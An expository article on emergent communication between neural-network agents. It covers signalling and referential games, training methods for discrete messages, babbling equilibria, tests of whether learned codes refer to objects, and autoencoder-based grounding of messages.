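# Grounding Emergent Communication: How Artificial Agents' Messages Can Be Tied to the World

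## How can agents that share no language come to send meaningful messages?

Emergent communication is a field of artificial intelligence that studies how agents develop their own messages while working on a shared task. Nobody assigns the messages a meaning in advance. The agents get a channel for sending symbols, a task that one of them cannot solve alone, and a reward when they succeed together. In current work the agents are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers (weights) that training changes in small steps to raise a score. The weights start out random, so the earliest messages are noise. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, describe success at communicating as the main thing that guides the agents from there.

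Researchers first used simulations of this kind to study how human language might have arisen. *Emergent Language*, a review of 181 publications by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), reports that interest surged between 2016 and 2018, when researchers turned to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Many of them hoped for agents that could eventually talk with people as well as with each other. But two agents can win every game with a code that nobody else can read. The review lists several attempts to ground such codes, including building messages on learned representations of what an agent observes, combining human examples with practice between agents, and using agents' games to fine-tune language models.

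### The signalling game and the referential game

The philosopher David Lewis described the signalling game in 1969. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) breaks a round into four steps. A speaker observes a state of the world that the listener cannot see. The speaker picks a signal from a fixed set and sends it. The listener sees the signal and picks an act. Both receive the same payoff if the act fits the state, and nothing otherwise. When play begins, no signal is connected to any state.

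Very simple learners can solve this game. In the version that Hu and colleagues analyse, the speaker has one urn for each state, holding balls whose colours stand for signals, and the listener has one urn for each signal, holding balls whose colours stand for acts. Each player draws a ball at random from the urn for the state or signal it observes. If the round succeeds, both players return their balls and each adds another of the same colour, so a choice becomes more likely in proportion to its past success. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process always ends in a perfect code.

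Most experiments with neural networks use a variant called the referential game. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) built theirs from photographs of 463 everyday concepts such as cats, apples and cars. The speaker sees two images, knows which one is the target, and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The listener receives the symbol, sees the same two images in random order, and points at one of them. Both agents earn 1 if the listener points at the target and 0 otherwise.

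A pretrained image-recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers. The speaker turns these lists into a score for each symbol in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, and uses them to draw one symbol. The listener converts the symbol and each candidate image into lists of numbers of equal length and measures how well the symbol's list matches each image's. The better an image matches, the more likely the listener is to choose it. The speaker and listener share no weights. After 50,000 training games, the agents succeeded in 99% or 100% of test games in every configuration that Lazaridou and colleagues tried. In a harder variant, the two agents saw different photographs of the same kinds of object (two breeds of dog, for example), and success ranged from 92% to 100%.

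Later versions of the game are harder. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017), the speaker saw only the target image, and the listener had to pick it out from among 127 others, so random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. The speaker could send strings of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. Some researchers use a reconstruction game, in which the listener sees no candidates and must rebuild the object from the message.

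### Why a discrete message stops ordinary training

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation. This procedure works backwards from the output to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the final error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. It requires each step's output to change smoothly with its input, but a speaker's choice of symbol jumps from one symbol to another. If a small change in the speaker's weights raises the probability of symbol 7 from 0.30 to 0.31, the listener still receives either symbol 7 or a different symbol, with nothing in between. The listener can learn in the usual way, but the error signal stops at the message and can't be used to adjust the speaker's weights.

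*Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) tabulates 34 main studies. Of these, 16 train their agents with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, 11 use REINFORCE, and most of the rest mix methods.

REINFORCE treats the message as a gamble and the reward as its result. The speaker sends a symbol, the game ends, and the update makes that symbol more probable for that object in proportion to the reward:

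$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(m)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(m \mid t)\big]$$

Here $t$ is the target, $m$ the message, $R$ the reward and $p_\phi(m \mid t)$ the probability that a speaker with weights $\phi$ sends $m$ when the target is $t$. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, because each game tests only the message the speaker sent. Subtracting a running average of past rewards from $R$ reduces the noise.

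The other remedy, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaces the abrupt choice by a smooth approximation. Adding a particular kind of random noise $g_k$ (Gumbel noise) to the logarithm of each symbol's probability $p_k$, and then taking the largest total, is an exact way to draw a symbol. Jang and colleagues swap "take the largest" for a soft version:

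$$w_k = \frac{\exp((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau)}$$

At a low temperature $\tau$, almost all the weight falls on one symbol, and raising $\tau$ spreads it over more symbols. In the straight-through version, the listener receives a discrete symbol, but backpropagation proceeds as though it had received the soft mixture. This mismatch makes the gradient estimate slightly biased, though it is less noisy than REINFORCE's. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) gives the usual rule that a smaller $\tau$ reduces bias but increases variance.

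Havrylov and Titov compared the two methods on their 128-image game. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates, and its codes were less effective, except when the speaker could send only one symbol, where REINFORCE did better. They also tried sending the soft mixture during training, but success fell by up to 20% when they tested with discrete symbols.

The methods also make different assumptions about the agents. REINFORCE needs only a reward that each agent can observe, whereas Gumbel-softmax needs the error signal to pass from the listener's network to the speaker's. Eccles et al. (2019) object in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that this in effect models several agents as a single entity.

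### How many codes win

Suppose the objects are a cup, a key and a shoe, equally likely, and the speaker has three symbols. A deterministic speaker assigns one symbol to each object, which it can do in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. If the listener responds as well as possible to each assignment, the scores are as follows.

| Speaker's code | Number of codes | Listener's best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A different symbol for each object | 6 | 100% |
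| Two objects share a symbol | 18 | 67% |
| The same symbol for every object | 3 | 33% |

In the bottom row, the speaker ignores the object, so the listener can only guess. In the middle row, the listener always identifies the odd object out and gets the other two right half the time.

All six codes in the top row earn the full reward, which is the same whether symbol 1 or symbol 2 stands for the cup. With ten objects and ten symbols there are 10! = 3,628,800 perfect codes. With ten objects and a vocabulary of 100, as in one of Lazaridou and colleagues' settings, the speaker has about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to give every object its own symbol. There are so many because a symbol in these games is just a position in a list, interchangeable with every other position. Random starting weights and random draws during training determine which code a given pair ends up with, so more training or a larger reward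 cannot steer the pair towards the code an outsider would have chosen.

Suppose two pairs of agents have each learned a perfect code for the cup, the key and the shoe, and the speaker of one pair plays with the listener of the other. Of the six codes the listener might have learned, one agrees with the speaker's on all three objects, three agree on exactly one, and two agree on none. If all six are equally likely, the mixed pair succeeds one time in three on average, no better than it would with no messages. The same holds for any number of objects, because two random one-to-one codes agree on one object on average. With ten objects, the mixed pair scores 10%. This problem also arises in real experiments. In *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) list the failure of independently trained agents to understand each other's messages among the field's recurring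 difficulties.

Training does not always produce a perfect code. Hu and colleagues prove that in larger games their urn learners can settle permanently on a flawed one. For the cup, key and shoe, their theorem implies that the learners may end up with two symbols for the cup and one for both the key and the shoe, and so succeed only two times in three. Neural agents can also settle on ambiguous codes. When Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) limited messages to two symbols in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, the speaker used only 31 distinct messages for 363 concepts, about 12 concepts per message. The listener still chose correctly among five candidates 92% of the time, because the wrong candidates seldom shared a message with the target. With accuracy that high, training gave the agents little incentive to develop a more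 precise code, though allowing longer messages raised accuracy to 98.5%.

### Cheap talk and the babbling equilibrium

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct effect on payoffs, which depend only on what the players do afterward. Messages in a referential game are cheap talk. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker sends symbols unrelated to what it sees and the listener ignores them. Neither can gain by changing alone, because the listener would ignore even informative symbols and would learn nothing by attending to uninformative ones.

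*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with two equally likely states and a listener who must name the right one. Both players earn 0.5 on average without a channel and 1 with a two-symbol code. Babbling, where messages carry no information, is still an equilibrium, so a training run that ends with an unused channel has converged to an equilibrium with a lower payoff.

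The gain in that example also depends on the two players having the same payoff. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed earlier that messages become less precise as the players' interests diverge. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, the listener does best by naming it exactly, and the speaker does best if the listener names a number that is $b$ higher. In equilibrium, the speaker can report only which of $N$ intervals contains the number, where $2bN(N-1) < 1$. A gap of 0.05 allows at most three intervals, and a gap of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25, the messages carry no information about the number, however many symbols are available. Referential games avoid this problem because the speaker and listener receive the same payoff.

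Even with identical rewards, agents that learn separately may never leave the babbling state. Eccles and colleagues explain why one agent's slight use of the channel may not lead the other to use it too. If the listener has one clearly best action without any message, a faint correlation between messages and states is not enough to make another action better, so the listener is right to keep ignoring the messages. Training also commonly rewards randomness to keep agents exploring, which pushes the speaker back towards noise.

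They measured the effect in two tasks, with 50 runs per setting. In the first, the speaker and listener each saw a different handwritten digit, the speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to give the sum of the digits. Agents trained separately with REINFORCE did not start to communicate in any of the 50 runs, and their success rate stayed at 10%, the rate for a listener who knows only its own digit. In the second task, called Treasure Hunt, one agent could find a treasure but never reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search tunnel by tunnel. In this task, 28% of runs beat the best score of agents without a communication channel.

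Eccles and colleagues then added two terms to the training objective. One rewarded the speaker for sending different messages in different situations (positive signalling), and the other rewarded the listener for acting differently on different messages (positive listening). With both, useful communication appeared in all 50 runs of the digit task and in 94% of Treasure Hunt runs. The terms encourage agents to use the channel but don't specify what any symbol should mean, and the resulting codes can be crude. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the first agent reported only whether the treasure lay in the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the others.

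Two small tasks are too little evidence that babbling is the normal outcome. Lazaridou and colleagues' agents also learned by REINFORCE from a shared reward, without any such help, and reached near-perfect success. One likely reason is that a random guess is right half the time in their two-image referential game but only about one time in nineteen in the digit task, so their agents are rewarded by chance far more often. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) reports simulations in which a reinforcement learner that started from pure babbling eventually found highly informative messages, though never fully revealing ones. Babbling looks like an avoidable risk of hard tasks and particular training settings.

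### Self-play and the meanings of "grounding"

Training among simulated partners, without people, is often called self-play, a term with two senses. In the broad sense, it covers any training in which simulated agents interact and earn reward for joint success, even if the speaker and listener are separate networks. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020) uses it this way, as does later work on supervised self-play, which adds human examples to the games. In the narrow sense, an agent plays with copies or earlier versions of itself, as the Go program AlphaGo did. Lazaridou and colleagues cite AlphaGo's mixture of self-play and human games as the inspiration for one of their experiments, although their speaker and listener are different networks. An agent that plays with its own copy starts with the same habits on both sides, whereas separate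 networks have to adapt to each other to develop a shared code. In both cases, the code may be useless with anyone outside the training.

Researchers call a code's connection to something beyond itself its grounding, though philosophers have long disputed what counts as grounding. The connection may be to the world. Bailey and colleagues, for example, call a language grounded in an environment if its messages stand for concepts found there. The connection may also be to human language, so that words keep the meanings people give them. This is a stricter demand than resembling English, because, as Havrylov and Titov point out, a code with the statistics of natural language may still use "red" for something that is not red. Or the connection may be to a partner's understanding, so that the listener takes from a message what the speaker used it to convey, whether or not anyone else would.

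## Does winning a communication game show that the messages are about the world?

Near-perfect scores in the referential game are less direct evidence that the agents have invented words than the way they use symbols, which Lazaridou and colleagues also examined. They grouped the 463 concepts by the symbol the speaker most often sent for each, then compared the groups with 20 human categories such as weapons and mammals. They measured purity, the share of concepts that belong to the most common category in their group. The best code scored 46%, compared with about 19% expected for randomly shuffled symbols. They concluded that the symbols seemed to capture general properties of the objects rather than low-level visual detail.

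Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game to test that conclusion (Baroni had also co-written the original paper). They used the same concepts, with 100 photographs of each from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and gave the speaker 100 symbols. They trained 100 pairs of agents, each from different random starting weights, on the original same-image game, and another 100 on a harder different-image game, where the two agents see different photographs of the same concepts. A pair succeeded if it won at least 80% of its validation games. In the same-image game 96 of the 100 pairs succeeded, but only 19 did in the different-image game.

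### Comparing what two agents see

Each agent converts an image into a list of numbers, called a representation. To find out which images have similar representations within each agent, Bouchacourt and Baroni used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience.

1. Take a set of images and measure how similar each pair is in one agent's representation. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
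2. Measure the same pairs in the other agent's representation, or in the original input.
3. Rank the pairs from most to least alike in each case, and correlate the two rankings. A score of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The method compares only rankings, so the two lists need not have the same length. Here is an invented example with three images.

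| Pair of images | Similarity in the input | Similarity for the speaker | Similarity for the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle and terrier | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Beagle and truck | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Terrier and truck | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The speaker and listener rank the pairs identically, so their score with each other is 1. The input ranks the pairs 1, 2, 3, while the speaker ranks them 3, 1, 2. The differences in rank are 2, 1 and 1, and the standard formula for a rank correlation gives

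$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2)}{3\,(3^2 - 1)} = -0.5$$

These two agents agree perfectly with each other, but for both of them a beagle resembles a truck more than it resembles a terrier.

The real agents behaved in much the same way. Bouchacourt and Baroni compared all pairs among 4,610 test images. In the successful same-image runs, the speaker and listener scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 each with the input. The researchers had predicted that both agents would stay close to the input, because the network that supplied it had learned to recognise these kinds of object. In the four failed runs, the agents matched each other less well (0.39) but stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the speaker and 0.42 for the listener).

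Two photographs of the same concept looked less alike to the speaker than they do in the input. On a scale where 0 is the average for all pairs, their similarity fell from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 for the speaker. The raw similarity of two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for the low match with the input, which is that agents that never have to tell one dog from another might blur all dogs together without losing the concept of a dog. Such blurring should make photographs of the same concept look more alike.

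The different-image game was meant to make the agents rely on concepts, and it helped a little. Successful agents scored 0.90 with each other and about 0.4 with the input. Photographs of the same concept still became less alike than in the input, though by a smaller amount (to 1.07), and photographs from the same broad category, such as mammals, became slightly more alike.

### Noise, swapped targets and relative comparison

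Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with pairs of random number lists, which depict nothing. In the best run of each version, agents trained on the same-image game still won 95% of games on this noise, and agents trained on the different-image game won 87%, while guessing would win 50%. The agents trained on the same-image game did better on noise than on the different-image game, where they won 72%.

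A simple strategy would produce this result. Suppose the speaker compares one number from each image's list, and sends symbol 1 if the target's number is higher and symbol 2 if it is lower. A listener that applies the same rule wins almost every game, on photographs or on noise. Symbol 1 then means something like "the higher one". The same photograph of a dog could get symbol 1 next to a cat and symbol 2 next to a lamp, so neither symbol is a name for dogs.

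Some of Lazaridou and colleagues' results also suggest that speakers compared the two images. One of their speaker designs won 99% of its games with only two symbols. If each symbol named a fixed class of images, the target and the other image would fall in the same class at least half the time. The listener would then have to guess, so the pair could win at most about 75% of games. With $K$ symbols the ceiling is $1 - 1/(2K)$, which is 95% for ten symbols, yet speakers limited to ten symbols won 100%. Lazaridou and colleagues interpreted the two-symbol codes as a rough division between living and non-living things, but that division alone could not have won more than 75% of games, so the speaker's choice of symbol must have depended on both images.

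In a last test, Bouchacourt and Baroni showed the speaker 1,000 pairs of noise lists twice, changing only which list was the target. The speaker's most probable symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. They took this as a further sign that the speaker was comparing the two lists, but it is weaker evidence than the rest. If the speaker had instead sorted each list into one of 100 equally common fixed categories and named the target's category, its symbol would also have changed about 99% of the time. Keeping the target and replacing the other input would be a cleaner test, because a symbol that names the target should then stay the same.

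The noise result shows that the agents can win without any concept of the objects, but not that their symbols are unrelated to concepts when the agents look at photographs. Purity on photographs is still above chance, and relative comparison can explain why. If animals tend to score high on the number that the speaker compares, many animals will end up under one symbol.

### Which games push messages towards objects

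Havrylov and Titov's 128-image game rules out this kind of comparison, because the speaker sees only the target. But the agents can still win with a hash, a short code that identifies an image from low-level detail without describing what it shows. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, measured how much different versions of this game reduce hashing. They used images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cars and birds.

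They counted how many of the five images that the listener rated most likely belonged to the target's class. They expected that if messages described only fingerprints, the count would approach 1 and images of the target's class would have an average rank of about 60 among the 128. If messages fully captured the object, the count would be 5 and the average rank about 7. A fairer baseline for fingerprints is a count of 1.4, because the four places not taken by the target, if filled at random, would contain 0.4 images of its class on average.

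| Version of the game | Success rate | Target-class images in the top five | Average rank of the target's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network learned from human labels, then frozen | 90% | 1.86 | 46.3 |
| Image network learned only by playing | 94% | 1.50 | 57.1 |
| Learned by playing, with images cropped and recoloured differently for each agent | 72% | 2.00 | 42.4 |
| Learned by playing, with the speaker's image rotated and the speaker also guessing the rotation | 72% | 2.05 | 42.9 |
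| Image network first trained without labels, then frozen, with the rotation task | 80% | 2.23 | 39.7 |
| Learned by playing, with both the separate crops and the rotation task | 53% | 2.22 | 37.2 |

The agents that learned everything by playing won most often, but their messages conveyed barely more about objects than a fingerprint of the image would. Messages from agents with the frozen network conveyed more about objects, but that network had already learned from human labels, so part of what the messages conveyed came from people. Mihai and Hare got a similar effect without labels by cropping and recolouring the image separately for each agent, which made simple fingerprints less reliable. Adding random noise to the speaker's image did almost nothing.

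Even the best version scored 2.23, much closer to the fingerprint baseline than to 5, and most of the gains came with lower success in the game. Mihai and Hare call their measure crude. A message that gave only the class would put the target in the listener's top five 36% of the time, but their agents managed 85% or more, so the messages contained something else, which might have been the colour of the car or a more robust fingerprint.

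In *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2021), Ohmer, Marino and colleagues pretrained the agents' vision networks to recognise 64 objects that differed in colour, size and shape, and biased some networks to treat, say, all red objects as similar. The bias affected what the agents' messages conveyed. In turn, agents whose code divided objects by certain attributes came to represent those attributes more accurately. A code can therefore seem well matched to human concepts because researchers built those concepts into the agents' vision.

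### Positive signalling and positive listening

In games where agents also act on their surroundings, researchers first have to establish that the messages do anything. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, formally defined the two properties that Eccles and colleagues later turned into training rewards. Positive signalling requires only that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening requires only that a message changes the receiving agent's behaviour.

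Lowe and colleagues showed that an agent's messages can predict its own actions without influencing its partner. Two agents saw a table of payoffs for each combination of their actions, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. The payoffs changed at random every round. Each agent's messages predicted its own next action. A standard measure of this link, called speaker consistency, was 0.20 in games with two actions each, against 0.001 for random messages. They then trained agents whose every message was replaced by a random one before the partner saw it. Speaker consistency was still 0.20, even though the original messages could not affect the partner.

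The correlation came from the network's design. The same layers fed both the action and the message, and they had learned to separate situations that called for different actions. Any message computed from these layers was likely to differ between those situations, even if the message part of the network received no training. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.03.

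To test for listening, they varied the message while holding everything else fixed and measured how much the partner's action probabilities changed. They call this the causal influence of communication. In 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games, changing the message had practically no effect. They also warn against removing the messages from trained agents to see whether the reward drops. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so a drop may mean only that the agents had never encountered an empty channel. Training a second pair of agents without a channel from the start avoids this problem.

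Intervening on messages is a good way to find out whether a listener uses them. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) treats high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for positive listening, and therefore for communication. But a message can vary with the target and influence the listener without referring to an object, as when a speaker sends a fingerprint of its input. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents must have met both conditions when they played on noise, since the symbol changed with the target and the listener could not have won 95% of games without responding to it.

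The definitions are also loose. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and proposes a stricter version that accounts for sensitivity. Peters and colleagues use a looser definition, which counts an agent as listening even if it disregards a message after processing it.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Two partners can win even if they understand a signal differently. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, had two agents take turns as speaker and listener. The speaker saw a state, red or green, and the listener had to open or close a switch. The speaker never saw what the listener did, and neither agent knew which action suited which state. They learned only from the shared reward.

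Suppose agents A and B must close a switch for red and open it for green. A sends "ba" for red, and B closes the switch on hearing it. B sends "ba" for green, and A opens the switch on hearing it. They win every round, although "ba" stands for red when it comes from A and green when it comes from B. In about 40% of 1,000 runs, the agents earned full reward while interpreting every signal in opposite ways.

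Kondylidis and colleagues exposed these cases by adding a newcomer. After 10,000 more rounds, the groups averaged a reward of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and −1 is the worst possible. Pairs that had interpreted the signals alike adapted to the newcomer and returned to full success, but the others did not. This test does not require looking inside the agents. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) describes interchangeability as an agent's ability to understand the language it produces. Testing for it would also reveal the mismatch, since A would misread its own "ba". Both tests detect disagreement between partners, but neither can show whether agents that do agree have agreed on anything a person would recognise.

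Other tests compare messages with a list of human concepts. *CtD* (2026) uses several, including context independence and concept best matching. Context independence is high when each concept has its own symbol and that symbol is used for little else. Concept best matching pairs each symbol with at most one concept to maximise how often the paired symbols and concepts occur together. These tests can detect symbols for concepts on the list but give no credit for anything else, and context independence also penalises synonyms.

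*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) automates the search for such regularities. Its algorithm groups messages by one attribute of the images, such as the first shape in a drawing, and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It combines several such positions into one pattern, and it discards positions where the symbol never changes across the dataset.

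For drawings of two shapes in some spatial relation, one set of speakers sent ten-symbol messages in which seven positions never changed. The algorithm found that the other three indicated, for example, when both shapes were filled. It found no pattern for the spatial relation, so it can reveal what a code leaves out. Listeners in this game chose correctly only 24% of the time, and at most 36% with other ways of processing the images. On cropped photographs of people, animals and round objects, listeners were right about 95% of the time, but the codes were harder to read. Each of one speaker's rules tied a whole string of symbols to a single attribute value, such as skateboarding.

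The algorithm can find only attributes that researchers have listed in advance. Because it requires a symbol to be the same in every message of a group, it will miss a pattern with a few exceptions. It also examines only the messages, so a rule it finds is evidence of signalling but does not show that the listener uses the rule.

Topographic similarity can be measured without matching individual words. It applies representational similarity analysis to messages: across pairs of inputs, it correlates the distance between the inputs with the number of symbols one must change to turn one message into the other. *From Grunts to Lexicons* treats a high score as a sign of a structured and grounded code. Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) object in *EmCom-Diffusion* that a code can preserve what is in an image without preserving these distances. In their agents' code, 82% of the image pairs whose messages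 differed by one symbol were visually dissimilar.

Omoto and Taniguchi test instead whether a model outside the game can recreate the image from the message, whereas the autoencoder method makes rebuilding the input part of the agents' own training. They trained a speaker and listener on 118,287 photographs, with messages of eight symbols. Then, without the listener, they adapted Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, to generate them from the speaker's messages. They gave it messages about 5,000 new photographs and compared its pictures with the originals. The similarity score was 0.25 for the agents' messages, 0.02 for random symbols and 0.44 for human captions. These scores were computed with DINOv2, an image network that the speaker also used to process the photographs, which may favour the messages. The ordering was the same with two other networks, but the gap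 between messages and random symbols was smaller (about 0.64 against 0.49).

The experiment also shows how much a success rate depends on the incorrect images shown alongside the target. With the same listener and messages, accuracy was 98.8% when the target was among 32 randomly chosen images, 71.4% when the other 31 were the ones most similar to it, and 49.8% when the target was among all 5,000 images.

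Redrawing images from the messages detects visual content that no list of concepts includes. The generator produces plausible pictures even from random symbols, however, so a convincing picture proves little unless it is compared with the original. The score also doesn't show whether the messages preserve the object, its texture or the layout of the scene. A code that gave each image an arbitrary string would fail the test, because the generator couldn't decode strings it wasn't trained on. But a code that used symbols consistently for textures could pass without naming any object. Only trials with human listeners can establish whether people would understand the messages.

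## Can an agent ground its messages by learning to compress what it sees?

Omoto and Taniguchi redrew images from messages to examine a code after training. Lin, Huh and colleagues had already made a similar kind of reconstruction part of training in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021). Each agent learns to compress what it observes into a short message from which it can rebuild the observation, and broadcasts that message to its partners.

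The design reduces the risk of babbling because the speaker's messages come to depend on what it sees even if no one uses them, which gives the listener something to learn from. This ties the messages to the world, or at least to the speaker's view of it, but not to human language. It ties them to a partner's understanding only if the partner learns to read them.

### How an agent builds and reads a message

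Each agent has a speaker part and a listener part. At each time step, the speaker part works as follows.

1. An image encoder, a network with four layers that detect local patterns, turns the pixels of the agent's current view into 128 numbers. These are the agent's features.
2. A second network compresses the features into ten numbers and rounds each of them to one of two values. The result is the message, one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible strings.
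3. During training, a decoder tries to recover the 128 features from the message alone.
4. The agent broadcasts the message, and the other agents receive it at the next time step.

The speaker's training signal is the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between the features $\phi(o)$ of an observation $o$ and the decoder's attempt $\hat\phi(o)$:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert \phi(o) - \hat\phi(o) \rVert^2$$

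Rounding blocks the error signal, as choosing a symbol does in a referential game, so Lin and colleagues use a straight-through estimate to let the signal through. The signal stays inside one agent because the decoder belongs to the speaker, so Eccles and colleagues' objection to passing error signals between agents does not apply.

The listener part converts each message from the previous step into 32 numbers, joins these lists, and condenses them into 128 numbers. It appends the agent's own image features and passes everything to a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. This network outputs a probability for each action and a prediction of future reward. Reinforcement learning trains it through a policy loss, and each agent minimises both losses together:

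$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda L_{\text{rec}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

Reward never trains the step that turns features into a message. That step learns only to preserve the speaker's own features. Reward still influences messages indirectly, because the agent uses the same image encoder for acting and communicating, so the features that help it act are also the ones it has to reconstruct. Some influence of this kind is probably necessary, because an image encoder trained by reconstruction alone could reach a loss of zero by producing the same 128 numbers for every view.

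### Three tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the method on three cooperative tasks.

- **CIFAR Game.** Two agents each see a different photograph from ten classes. They exchange messages for five steps, and then each names the class of the other's photograph. A correct answer earns 0.5, so a pair's average reward equals its share of correct answers, which is 0.1 for guessing.
- **RedBlueDoors.** Two agents move in a 10 × 10 grid, and each sees only the 3 × 3 area around it. Both earn 1 if the red door opens before the blue one. Opening the blue door first ends the game with no reward. One agent could open both doors, so messages are useful but not essential.
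- **FindGoal.** Three agents look for a green square in a 15 × 15 grid with 25 obstacles, and each sees a 7 × 7 area. They can all find it alone, so the measure is how many steps pass before the last one arrives.

They compared their agents with agents that had no channel, agents whose messages learned from reward, and agents that learned from reward plus the two terms Eccles and colleagues used to encourage positive signalling and positive listening. As an upper reference, they let agents broadcast the full, uncompressed internal state of the network that chooses their actions. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

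| Messages | CIFAR Game (reward) | RedBlueDoors (reward) | FindGoal (steps, fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Trained by reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Trained by reward, with the two extra terms | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Trained to rebuild the speaker's features | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |
| Full internal state | 0.346 | 0.912 | 111.1 |

The gain on RedBlueDoors is large, and the comparison is with agents trained without a channel from the start, which Lowe and colleagues recommend as the fair baseline. Grouping about 4,000 messages from this task by similarity gave clusters that matched recognisable situations, such as neither agent seeing a door or the red door standing open. After the red door opened, the other agent's actions became much less random, which did not happen with agents trained without the autoencoder.

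The CIFAR Game result is more modest, with agents correctly naming about one photograph in three. The ten-bit limit is unlikely to be the cause, because ten classes need fewer than four bits and agents that broadcast their full internal state did no better. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) divides such a shortfall into three losses. Some useful content may never reach the message, some may reach it but not be taken in by the listener, and some may be taken in without leading to the right action. Reconstruction training addresses the first loss and leaves the other two to reward.

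Reward-trained messages do not always fail as badly as they did in RedBlueDoors. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) rebuilt Lin and colleagues' autoencoder method and six others for a task in which a simulated drone sees which of four sectors contains a goal and a ground vehicle must drive there. Each message could hold two bits, just enough to name a sector. The autoencoder method succeeded 93.1% of the time, and RIAL, a standard way of training messages by reward, succeeded 99.8% of the time. The best scripted strategy without messages reached 24%. All seven methods scored at least 93%, so the task is too easy to rank them, but it shows that a code can arise from reward alone. One likely reason for the difference is that the vehicle earned a little reward for every metre of progress, whereas agents in RedBlueDoors earned nothing until they opened both doors in the right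 order.

### Why reward did not improve the speaker

Lin and colleagues tried to build on the autoencoder with reward, which might teach the speaker to send what its partners need. They added a network that took the autoencoder's compressed features as input and learned from reward to choose messages. Performance fell on CIFAR Game and RedBlueDoors and stayed about the same on FindGoal. Training for up to a million iterations did not help, and neither did training the autoencoder and the reward-driven part in turns.

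Their explanation is that rewards for messages bear little relation to what the speaker sees, so the rewards push its network in conflicting directions, and the speaker and listener again have to search for a code together. They did not test this directly. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the added network chooses the messages and the listener no longer receives the string the autoencoder produced.

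A second experiment, in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (Lo, Foerster and colleagues, 2023), removed that complication. It kept the autoencoder's messages and let the listeners' reward signal flow back into the part of the speaker that produces them. The results were generally worse again, except on FindGoal, where they were similar. The finding has held up in two designs, although both used small grid worlds or small images and similar learning algorithms.

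Chauhan and Bera's work suggests that much of the difficulty comes from having to find a code. In one of their tasks, two robot arms carry a bar to a target that only one of them can see. When the speaker learned from scratch by reward, the arms succeeded 56% of the time, barely better than the 49% of arms that exchanged no messages. When training started with a listener that already understood a simple hand-written code, success rose to 86%, close to the 94% reached with the hand-written code itself. These agents had also inherited movement skills and had trained for twice as long, so the listener may not account for the whole gain. Still, the experiment makes learning easier by giving the speaker a listener that already understands a code, much as Lin and colleagues' autoencoder method gives the listener a speaker whose messages are already informative.

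### Do the agents share a language?

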